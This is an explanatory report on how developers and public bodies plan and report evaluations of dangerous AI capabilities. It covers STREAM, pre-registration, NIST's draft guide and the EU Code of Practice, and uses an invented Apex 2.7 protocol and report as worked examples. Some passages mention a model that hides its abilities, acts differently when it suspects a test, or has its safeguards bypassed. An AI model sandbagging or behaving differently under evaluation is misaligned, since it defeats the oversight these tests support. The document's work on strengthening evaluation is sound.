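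The one-hour threshold is now mainly of historical interest. METR currently measures the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The old and new horizons are calculated differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the strongest models are so far past an hour that the 2024 rule could hardly clear any of them today, which shows that a threshold fixed in advance can go out of date faster than the method around it.

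### A specimen protocol

The table shows a protocol for the Apex 2.7 test that the fictional developer would register before the first run. The 48 questions, the 60% threshold and the grading panel are adapted from sample passages by McCaslin and colleagues, and the other details are invented. The last column gives the matching item numbers in SPIRIT, the checklist for clinical trial protocols by Chan and colleagues. The matching treats the model as the counterpart of the drug.

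| Entry | What the plan fixes | Would SPIRIT require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Project goal | Find out whether Apex 2.7 could help a small group with undergraduate training to overcome failed experiments. | Yes: rationale and objectives (9a, 10) |
| Technical objective | Measure the share of laboratory steps that the model gets wholly right. | Yes: primary outcome (16) |
| Model | The near-final version without safeguards, identified by version number. | Yes: the intervention, in enough detail to repeat it (15a) |
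| Questions | 48 unpublished laboratory-troubleshooting questions with an average of six steps, and the evidence that they measure the skill. | Yes: instruments, with their reliability and validity (25a) |
| Elicitation | A senior-scientist prompt, databases, calculators and the best scaffolding that staff can build using separate practice questions. Staff make no changes once the main test starts. | Partly: a full description (15a), but not a best effort |
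| Number of answers | Ten attempts at each question, 480 answers in all, with the reason for that number. | Yes: sample size (19) |
| Grading | Three of five microbiologists mark each answer, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and discuss disagreements. | Yes: blinding and data collection (24a, 25a) |
| Missing data | Staff rerun refusals and software failures. A step on which graders cannot agree counts as correct. | Yes (27c) |
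| Main analysis | The average score for a single attempt and the average for the best of five attempts, both from the same answers. Each has a 95% confidence interval that allows for variation between questions and between attempts. | Yes: statistical methods (27a) |
| Comparison | 60%, the level that science undergraduates reach, with details of how they took the test. | Yes: choice of comparator (9b) |
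| Decision rule | The developer rules out expert-level skill only if the top of the interval is below 60% for both scores. Otherwise it treats the skill as possibly present and runs further tests. | No |
| Exploratory analyses | Scores by type of laboratory technique, and the score of the final version with safeguards. | Yes: additional analyses (27d) |
| Changes | Staff log each change with its date and reason, and report the original analysis beside any new one. | Partly: a plan for telling people about important changes (31) |
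| Registration and publication | The developer registers the plan without the questions, lets a third party see the full version, and publishes the result whatever it is. | Mostly: registration, access and dissemination (4, 5, 8) |
| Roles and interests | Who designed, ran and graded the test, who can alter or delay the report, and who would profit from a release. | Yes (3a, 3c, 7b) |

Some of these choices only make sense for a test that could rule out a danger. The original graders dropped responses they could not agree on, but this protocol counts an unresolved step as correct. The convenient mistake in such a test is a score that is too low, which could wrongly rule out the danger.

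The plan also settles the dispute over best-of-five scoring. Under its rule, the developer could not claim that expert-level skill was absent, because the model's best-of-five average was 63.7%. A developer could also defend a rule that scores only single attempts if it registered the rule and the reason for it before the first run.

Writing the plan also shows a team how much grading it needs before it hires anyone. With three graders for each of 480 answers, the experts have 1,440 markings to do. Ten separate rounds of best-of-five would need 2,400 answers and 7,200 markings, which the team can avoid by using the same ten attempts for both scores. Carro and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the complaint that pre-registration takes too much work up front. They argue that a team that plans late may find it has too little data for its analysis.

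SPIRIT has no equivalent of the decision rule. It requires guidelines on when to stop a trial early, but not a statement of what the sponsor will do with the final result. It also doesn't require testers to elicit the strongest possible performance. A drug company already wants to show its product's full effect, so a trial protocol mostly has to guard against exaggeration. A developer hoping to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability has the opposite incentive, so a protocol copied from SPIRIT would not guard against weak elicitation.

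SPIRIT covers the people behind a test more fully than PREP-Eval does. Its checklist includes the names and roles of the protocol's contributors, the sponsor's authority over the report, and the main investigators' conflicts of interest. PREP-Eval has evaluators consider how their priorities and expectations might bias the work, but its checklists don't include disclosing financial interests or blinding the graders. It also treats team members' names as something to remove before registration. That may be harmless for a small team testing a customer service tool. But when a developer tests its own frontier model, outsiders need to know who chose the questions and who could have held back the result. The developer could add both to a PREP-Eval plan in a few lines.

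## What must a standard evaluation report disclose?

Registering a plan does little for readers who never learn how the test went, and most of them must rely on the model report alone. STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is probably the most detailed standard for what a model report should disclose about dangerous capabilities. Its first version covers only ChemBio benchmarks.

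### Origins and goals

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, made in 2024 for analysing developers' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three of the eight authors each drafted a standard from it, and they then merged their drafts. They sent the merged draft to 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies, chosen for their knowledge of transparency standards, ChemBio evaluations or the misuse of chemistry and biology.

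The team wrote down four goals before drafting. Developers should not be able to comply with empty phrases, so the team replaced vague questions about how a test was developed with specific ones, such as what experience the question-writers had. Compliance should take a safety team little more work than a rigorous evaluation already does. Developers should not have to publish anything dangerous or commercially secret. Reviewers who mark the same report should mostly agree.

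McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two real model reports against a near-final draft of the standard to check how well they agreed, and then clarified the wording. They gave no figure for this agreement, although STREAM asks developers for one when people grade a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the finished standard to three reports and found some subjective judgement unavoidable. They settled most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote.

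### How the scoring works

The 28 criteria fall into six groups: three on the threat, nine on the test and its grading, three on elicitation, three on the model's scores, five on comparisons, and five on the conclusions. Some are alternatives, since a developer describes either human graders or an automated one. A single test therefore usually has to meet 19 to 23 of them.

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A report earns 0.5 points if it contains everything in the minimum, and 1 point if it also contains all or most of the rest. A report missing any of the minimum earns 0, whatever else it contains. Reviewers score each test separately, but score the conclusions once for the whole report.

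The information has to be in the model report itself, because readers would otherwise have to collect it from many papers and might not notice that the developer ran the test differently. For example, a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark creators' paper.

McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests only if it earns full marks on every applicable criterion. They included the half point to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined came close to meeting the full-marks standard.

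### Thresholds and what a low score proves

The criteria on threat relevance require the developer to name the attackers it is worried about, explain what each test measures, and include a sample question with an answer. The most demanding criterion concerns thresholds. A rule-in threshold, the counterpart of a rule-out threshold, is a score at or above which evaluators will conclude that the model has the capability.

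One test can seldom both rule a capability out and rule it in. To rule a capability out, evaluators want a test that is easier than the real task, so that a model that fails the test probably can't do the task either. To rule one in, they want a test about as hard as the real task. The fictional developer of Apex 2.7 thinks its questions are much easier than helping with a real experiment, so a score below its 60% threshold can rule the capability out, but a score above it can't rule the capability in.

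To meet the minimum, a developer must state whether a test could give strong evidence either way, or that the test plays no part in its safety assessment. Full credit requires the threshold, the reason for it, and whether the developer set it before or after running the test. Readers need the threshold to judge whether a score of, say, 47.3% is reassuring, and the timing to know whether the developer set the threshold just above a score it had already seen.

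Even a threshold set in advance leaves open how much a low score proves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a way to think about this. Let q₁ be the probability that a test procedure elicits the harmful behaviour from a model that has the capability, and q₀ the probability that it appears to do so from a model that lacks it. By Bayes' rule, a negative result multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

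(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Let q₀ be the probability that a model without the capability tests positive, and q₁ the probability that a model with it does. Suppose q₀ is 0.1. If q₁ is 0.95, a negative result divides the odds that the model has the capability by 18. If poor prompting has lowered q₁ to 0.5, it divides them by only 1.8. To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a reference model already known to have the capability. STREAM does not require one, and a developer can earn full credit with a brief justification, such as a human score.

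### The test and its graders

The nine criteria on the test cover the number of questions, the form of the answers, the answer key and the grading. The form of the answers can change what a reader concludes. Reed and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's report on o3, which included a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on it o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who saw only the first scores would have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. STREAM requires developers to report and justify any departure from the test designers' recommended method.

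When an AI model grades the answers, the developer must report whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another automated grader. For full credit, the developer must also report a measure of how well the grades agreed, or explain why nobody compared them. In the sample passage, three microbiologists grade a random 192 of the 1,920 answers, and the rank correlation between their grades and the automated grader's is about 0.8.

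That figure is limited evidence that the grader's scores are accurate, because rank correlation measures only whether two graders put the answers in the same order. A grader that marked every answer ten points lower than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them, but it could turn a true score of 65% into 55%, below the rule-out line. A careful developer would also report the average difference between the two sets of marks, but the standard does not call for it.

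### Elicitation

Developers have to identify the model version they tested, list the active safeguards, and describe how they tried to bypass them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing versions with and without safeguards, partly because removing safeguards can damage a model. They cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two ChemBio tests.

The most demanding criterion here concerns how staff tried to bring out the model's best performance. At a minimum, the developer reports the prompting, how many answers the model gave, how staff chose among them, and whether the model had tools or scaffolding. For full credit, the developer also explains how it arrived at the prompts, gives examples, describes the tools and scaffolding, and states the settings, including any limits on time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

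One such limit can determine the whole result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a test called SecEval that allowed five tokens per answer. The service the auditors used to run GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions returned an error message. The scoring software searched those messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. In a rule-out test, the same fault would have looked like evidence of safety. If the developer had published the limit beside the score, an informed reader could have spotted the problem.

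*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by government testers from Britain, Australia and the EU, reports that their baseline cyber runs used ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a stated level of randomness and two programming tools. The testers also examined how often the token limit caused a failure. STREAM does not ask for that figure, though it would help readers judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the token limit.

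The standard also does not require developers to report how hard staff looked for better prompts and tools. The sample passage mentions six researchers working for eight weeks, but developers only have to describe their effort to get past safeguards. A reader could know every setting and still not know whether another team would have quickly found better ones.

### Scores and uncertainty

A developer must report an average or another suitable summary of the scores, with a measure of uncertainty. For full credit, it must also report the number of runs and give the results as numbers, not only in a graph.

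Apex 2.7's results show why the number of runs matters. Its scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so a single run scoring 47.3% would have had a 95% interval of about 31% to 63%, which includes the threshold. Ten runs narrow the interval to between 42.1% and 52.5%. A report that gave only the average would look the same in both cases. McCaslin and colleagues let the developer choose the measure of uncertainty, so a reported interval may reflect only the variation between runs and not how the score might change with a different set of 48 questions.

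Developers must also disclose whether they tested the model under substantially different conditions, and what happened. For full credit, they must say whether the published score is the highest they got under any condition. These disclosures are the standard's main defence against a developer that reports its weakest attempt at elicitation. Full credit also requires developers to say whether they checked for test questions in the training data.

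In the sample table, extra scaffolding alone raises Apex 2.7's score to 52.6%, with an interval whose upper end is 57.3%, so the test would still rule out the capability. The 63.7% score that crossed the threshold also required more compute and best-of-five scoring. Because the table adds both in one step, a reader can see that the conclusion depends on them but not which mattered more.

### Comparisons with people

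A developer that compares its model with people must report who they were, how they scored, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited them and what incentives it offered. In the sample passages, the 15 experts had eight hours, could use the internet but not AI tools, and earned $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores.

The experts averaged 62% (95% interval: 51.7% to 72.3%), barely above the undergraduates' 60%. A reviewer who saw both averages in a real report should ask whether the test measures expertise at all, a question that neither average would raise alone.

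McCaslin and colleagues warn that unmotivated participants lower the human score, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A human score that is too high is a greater worry when it sets a rule-out threshold, because a model can then score higher and still fall below the threshold. In the sample, microbiologists score 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery. A developer that counted only answers in each expert's own speciality could raise its threshold by several points.

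A developer without human scores has to explain why it has none and offer another comparison, such as an earlier model's scores. If it compares each new model only with the previous one, each increase may look small even as the total increase becomes alarming.

### From the scores to a decision

The five criteria on conclusions cover how the developer interpreted its results. The developer must state how capable or risky it considers the model and what it did as a result. For full credit, it must also explain which tests influenced the conclusion most and what other evidence it used.

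The report must also state its falsification conditions, meaning the results that would have changed its conclusion, especially those that would have led to a higher risk level. For full credit, it states whether these conditions were registered beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. In the sample, the developer would have moved the model to a higher risk tier if it met at least three of five conditions. These included beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.

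Outsiders can challenge conditions like these once a report discloses them. For example, in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the core tasks. A model that raised this to 30% would have more than quadrupled the share who succeeded, but it would not have met the condition.

Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, which makes it hard to write exact conditions in advance. They suggest that such developers register an indicative set of conditions, which they can revise as they learn more.

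Developers also have to disclose how much time their safety teams had to interpret the results before release, and full credit requires an approximate figure. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in some past releases, teams had only hours or days. In the sample, the team has two weeks. Readers would put less trust in the conclusion of a team that had two days to interpret a dozen difficult tests.

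They must also report notable disagreements or uncertainties and, for full credit, explain how they handled them. In the sample, three of the eight core members of the safety team object to the risk rating. One thinks the tests with novices were more worrying than the numbers suggest, another wants four to six more weeks of red-teaming, and the third expects the model to cross the threshold within three months. An outside panel votes two to one for the rating, and the company keeps it but agrees to retest the model sooner. Without this account, readers could not tell from the rating how close the decision was. Because only insiders know whether anyone disagreed, outsiders can hardly contradict a developer that reports no dissent.

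The remaining criterion is a forecast of how much the model's performance might improve as people find better ways to use it, within three to six months of release, or 12 to 24 months if its weights are public. The sample forecast is a rise to about 1.3 times the original performance within four months. Applied to Apex 2.7's 47.3%, that gives 61.5%, which is above the threshold the developer used to rule out the danger.

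### Attestation

Some of this information could help an attacker. A developer can omit it without losing points if the report confirms that the developer gave it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues advise developers to share the full details with a third party that can check whether the work followed best practice and publicly vouch for it. The rule is looser for ways of getting past safeguards, which a developer may omit after sharing them with at least one third party.

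Developers can often redact the dangerous part of a sample question. The sample question on bioweapons omits the pathogen, the genetic change and the steps of the answer, but readers can still see how detailed an answer the test requires. The developer also reports that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Developers may also worry that a published question will end up in a model's training data, but Reed and colleagues think that publishing one question is much less risky than publishing a whole benchmark.

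The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts similar information by audience. Developers would publish high-level findings, results on public benchmarks and the limitations of their studies. They would share full threat models and in-depth methods only within trusted networks, and keep the model's specific vulnerabilities and their private datasets to themselves. The Forum described the tiers as its member companies' preliminary thinking. The tiers conflict with STREAM on elicitation, where full credit requires highly detailed public reporting. An attestation lets a developer satisfy both by publishing an outline and having a third party vouch for the rest.

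The value of an attestation depends on who gives it and what they checked. STREAM does not specify how the third party should examine the material or whether the developer may pay for the work. An institute that confirms only that it received a description of the elicitation tells readers far less than one whose staff reran part of the test.

### A paragraph graded and rewritten

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a developer might publish about Apex 2.7.

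> We ran our laboratory-troubleshooting benchmark, a rule-out test of 48 written questions, on Apex 2.7, prompting it to reason step by step. It averaged 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%), well below science undergraduates. We conclude that the model does not pose a high risk of biological misuse, and we have released it with our standard safeguards.

It sounds careful and includes a confidence interval, but a strict reviewer would give it 2 out of 9 points on nine of the criteria.

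| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.5 | It identifies a rule-out test but gives no threshold, reason or timing. |
| Number of questions | 1 | The number is enough when the developer used the whole test. |
| Elicitation | 0 | It covers prompting but not sampling, tools or scaffolding, which are all part of the minimum. |
| Uncertainty and runs | 0.5 | It gives an interval but not the number of runs. |
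| Other conditions | 0 | It does not disclose whether staff tried any. |
| Human scores | 0 | "Well below" is not a figure. |
| Falsification conditions | 0 | It gives none. |
| Time for interpretation | 0 | It gives none. |
| Disagreements | 0 | It does not mention whether there were any. |

A version that earns all nine points could read as follows. The added details are invented.

> We use this benchmark as a rule-out test. A score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model cannot troubleshoot experiments at expert level, because the questions are easier than real laboratory work. We set this threshold before the first run and used all 48 questions. We prompted the model to answer as a senior scientist and reason step by step. We chose this prompt from twelve candidates, using separate practice questions, and print it in the appendix. The model could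 search a database of scientific papers and use a chemistry calculator, through a simple program that let it take up to 20 steps. We limited each answer to 8,000 tokens and 45 seconds, set the temperature to 0.7, and scored a single answer to each question. We did no fine-tuning. Over ten full runs the model averaged 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%). With more scaffolding and computing, and counting the best of five answers to each question, it averaged 63.7% (58.9% to 68.5%), our highest result under any condition. We searched the training data for the questions and found none. Forty undergraduates took the same test on a survey form, without AI tools, and averaged 60% (55% to 65%). We conclude that the model does not pose a high risk of biological misuse, because a novice could not tell which of five answers was best. A single-answer average of 60% or more would have led us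 to the opposite conclusion. We registered this rule with a government AI institute before testing. Our safety team had two weeks to consider the results before release. Two of its eight members argued that an attacker could try all five answers in a laboratory. Two of the three outside experts who reviewed the question supported our conclusion.

The developer has not changed its conclusion, and the two dissenters may well be right. But readers of the new version can see that the best-of-five result crossed the threshold and can debate whether it should count.

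### What STREAM leaves out

STREAM rates only the reporting, so the rewritten paragraph earns full marks whether or not its conclusion is sound. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. They warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. They also admit that some requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored one.

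The standard does not cover red-teaming or human uplift studies, although McCaslin and colleagues consider uplift studies increasingly important. They interviewed people who had run such studies and offer provisional advice. One difficulty is keeping the comparison group from using AI, because search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. They want developers to report how they handled this, how they recruited participants, what AI training the participants had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which effects the study was too small to detect.

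*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that system cards give the scores of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with the ratio between them and confidence intervals. But a language model has no score of its own in laboratory work like that in Hong and colleagues' trial, because it cannot handle the equipment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

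Reed and colleagues were still using version 1 as the latest available in October 2025. GovAI's page for the paper by McCaslin and colleagues listed no successor in January 2026, and no later version or extension to cyber or any other domain appears to have come out by early October 2026. Broader proposals include *Evaluation Cards*. Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited academic papers, offer VERSIO-AI, a checklist for published claims about what AI can do. They would like other reporting frameworks to absorb it, and would keep it as a separate document only for evaluations that no framework covers. The settings in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* are a useful model for cyber tests, but they come from a joint exercise in testing methods, which does not set out what a developer should publish.

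## What do governments and public bodies ask evaluators to document?

Researchers wrote PREP-Eval and STREAM and can't make anyone follow them. Public bodies have more authority, and by late 2026 several had published their own expectations. Their most detailed texts are voluntary guidance. The laws that bind developers are much less detailed about how to run a test and mostly cover what developers must tell regulators or the public.

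### NIST's draft guide to benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to benchmarks that software grades without a person judging each answer. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI, and drew on its own work evaluating frontier models with US companies.

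The draft has three stages.

1. **Objectives and benchmarks.** Evaluators define what they want to learn, then choose benchmarks that can tell them.
2. **Implementation.** They design the protocol, write the code, run the test while tracking the results, and look for bugs.
3. **Analysis and reporting.** They carry out the statistical analysis, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through these stages practice by practice. The NIST draft identifies the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of questions as two sources of variation in a score, since a different set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different result. A developer that followed the draft would consider both sources, whereas STREAM lets a developer report only the variation between runs. A separate publication,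 AI 800-3, covers the statistical models that NIST recommends for this.

CAISI suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as the overall score. It describes releasing transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) as an emerging practice.

The draft overlaps only partly with pre-registration. Both have evaluators start by stating what they want to find out. But NIST puts statistical analysis in the third stage, after the runs, while a team that pre-registers fixes its main analysis before it has any data. A team could follow NIST's stages in order and still choose its metric after seeing which one gave the more convenient answer. It would at least have to disclose the metric, and a careful reader might question the choice.

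Comments on the draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In July, an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the first draft. NIST has since opened other drafts to comment, including AI 200-2 in August. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on uplift studies in November, with comments due by 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's current term.) Uplift studies are a gap in both PREP-Eval and STREAM, so that draft could matter more for evaluating dangerous capabilities than AI 800-2 does.

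### What researchers and civil society asked NIST to change

Developers and people who use or study AI systems commented on AI 800-2. The main criticism in two of the public comments concerns the first stage, where evaluators decide what to measure.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure reliability as well as accuracy. They divide reliability into four parts: consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with small changes in wording or conditions), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail), and safety (how bad its failures are). They ran more than 500 benchmark tests on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their combined measure of the first three parts barely improved.

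Agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose two agents each average 70% on the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. The Princeton team runs each task five times. Over five runs, A would solve 70 tasks every time and never solve the other 30. B would solve only about 17 every time but nearly all 100 at least once.

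A company that wants dependable software would prefer A, because the company could learn which 30 tasks not to give it. An evaluator worried about misuse should be more concerned about B, because an attacker who can try five times and recognise a success would succeed on almost every task. The researchers make the first point, and the second follows from the same arithmetic.

The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. They are also asking NIST to adopt a framework they designed. Running every task five times costs about five times as much, which matters for long agent tasks. Their warning about answer keys applies more widely. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, errors in the key made agents look overconfident because the benchmark penalised them for correct answers. When the team used only tasks with verified answers, almost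 every agent's predictability score improved.

They also want NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a condition of any serious safety evaluation. They used a language model to check transcripts against rules such as "charge the correct amount", and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in τ-bench, which the final scores would not have shown. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a trusted third party would usually have to read the transcripts instead of the public.

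The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups submitted NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. It concluded that the most important decisions came in the first stage, because a well-run evaluation can still miss a harm that nobody set out to measure. The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice to test for discrimination by checking whether a system treats people differently when they differ only in a protected characteristic such as race, and whether it leaves one group with worse outcomes. They also ask for stricter standards in those fields, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

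The letter gives no results from the housing test, but it describes two problems that a protocol could address. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The team also used an outside AI model as its grader, and realised that the provider could withdraw it and break the evaluation. The groups therefore want a documented procedure for replacing the grader. Without one, a team might change graders halfway through a comparison and mistake the effect of the change for a difference between models.

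In some of their requests, the groups ask NIST to "require" certain tests, which AI 800-2 can't do because CAISI wrote it as voluntary guidance. CAISI could add the tests as recommendations instead.

NIST does not appear to have replied publicly to either comment. A final version would be the natural place to do so. CAISI said in January that it did not plan to publish the feedback, though the emails might be subject to public disclosure. When NIST (2026) opened the AI 200-2 draft for comment in August, it said it might release the comments it received.

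### The international guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network) links government bodies in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CAISI hosted a meeting of members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026) reported that the early consensus there reflected much of CAISI's work, including AI 800-2.

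In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *Best Practice*. They wrote it for the growing number of third-party evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute. The guide covers existing automated tests. It does not cover red-teaming, uplift studies, the particular problems of testing agents, or the interpretation of results. For example, a third-party evaluator could use it to run the Apex 2.7 benchmark but would need other guidance to interpret a score of 47.3%.

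Its advice on protocols is more specific than NIST's order of stages. Evaluators should state what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything, and include this in their report. They should also precisely define, in advance, the ability they want to measure. The glossary describes pre-registration as best practice, meaning that evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

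Drafting the report first is a useful addition to PREP-Eval. Once a team has written its results table with blank cells, it can't drop a row without someone on the team noticing. But the definition doesn't mention a public registry, a time stamp or an outside reviewer. A company could approve its own plan and keep it private, and outsiders couldn't spot a change. The guide's main text also doesn't include pre-registration among the steps evaluators should follow.

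The strictest advice is about elicitation. Evaluators who improve their prompts by trying them on the test questions will overstate how well the model would do on new ones, a mistake the guide calls one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves;
- 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings;
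- 20% to 30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished improving the prompts.

Applying this to Apex 2.7's 48 questions would leave only 10 to 14 for the final score. The uncertainty from the choice of questions would be about twice as large as with all 48, a serious problem for a test meant to rule out a danger. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of questions usually matters more, so a small test needs separate practice questions.

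In a rule-out test, overstating a model's score is less dangerous than understating it. If a developer tunes prompts on the test questions and the model still scores below the threshold, the developer has a stronger case that the model lacks the capability, because the tuning gave it an unfair advantage. Keeping the tuning and test questions separate matters most when evaluators compare models or claim that a model can do something.

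Evaluators should record every change they make during elicitation, the reason for it, and its effect on the score, along with any settings they tried and dropped. These records would show how hard staff looked for better prompts, filling a gap in STREAM.

The Network also addresses the conflict between comparing models fairly and getting the best performance from each. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way. They should keep the prompt fixed to learn how it works on several models, but they may need a different prompt for each model to learn what it can do at its best. Requiring identical prompts could make a dangerous model look safe because the prompt suited another model better.

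Evaluators should report standard errors, confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty, and should use a power analysis where possible to decide how many questions they need. They should check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. If the model writes that it thinks it is being tested, they should report that too, because it may behave differently in real use. The guide adds that a model can suspect a test without saying so, and that researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure this.

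### What evaluators should share

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post in the AAIMES Network series covers reporting, which the Network's guide mostly leaves out. It recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and disclose at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator would disclose its relationship with the developer so that readers could decide whether they wanted another test.

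The institute wants confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, although it would rank higher on a leaderboard.

Evaluators should withhold dangerous questions, details of successful attacks on safeguards, and test questions that might end up in training data. They can still describe how they created and checked the questions. How much they disclose should depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes would get more sensitive material, and the developer may need the full details of any weakness to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum's disclosure tiers are similar, but under them a company would keep specific vulnerabilities to itself. The Canadian institute suggests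 that evaluators could share attack methods securely with government institutes as well as developers.

The post sets out principles but doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so two evaluators could both claim to follow it and publish very different reports. It also warns that too much standardisation could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

### From guidance to pledges

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Evaluators told NPR that they have no uniform rules and face conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the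 companies they assess. An evaluator hired under the accord could use the Network's guide as its standard, but only if the company agreed.

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely through society. It requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks.

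The Act doesn't specify which tests count, so evaluators' choices can change the results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice prioritises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. They reworded the questions or placed them in simulated work settings, then tested 18 models. When they scored each model on its worst response to a question instead of its average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

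Some of that fall is likely an artefact, because the lowest of several scores will be below the average by chance alone, and a reviewer judged that only 83% of the sampled rewrites still tested the same harm. Even so, two providers could use identical benchmarks and give a regulator very different figures unless someone specifies how to combine the results.

The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and providers that don't sign have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

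Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for evaluations. As the Network points out, it requires them to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the same three aims as in RAND's suggestions. The Code gives examples of evidence for each one:

- For internal validity, a provider can point to a large enough sample, measures of statistical significance and power, checks that the test questions were not in the training data, and graders who work blind.
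- For external validity, it can show that the test conditions resemble real use.
- For reproducibility, it can have outsiders repeat the test, or give the Commission's AI Office the data, code and details of the method.

Signatories also have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which should match what realistic attackers could achieve and reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities. They must give evaluators enough time and resources. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find qualified ones.

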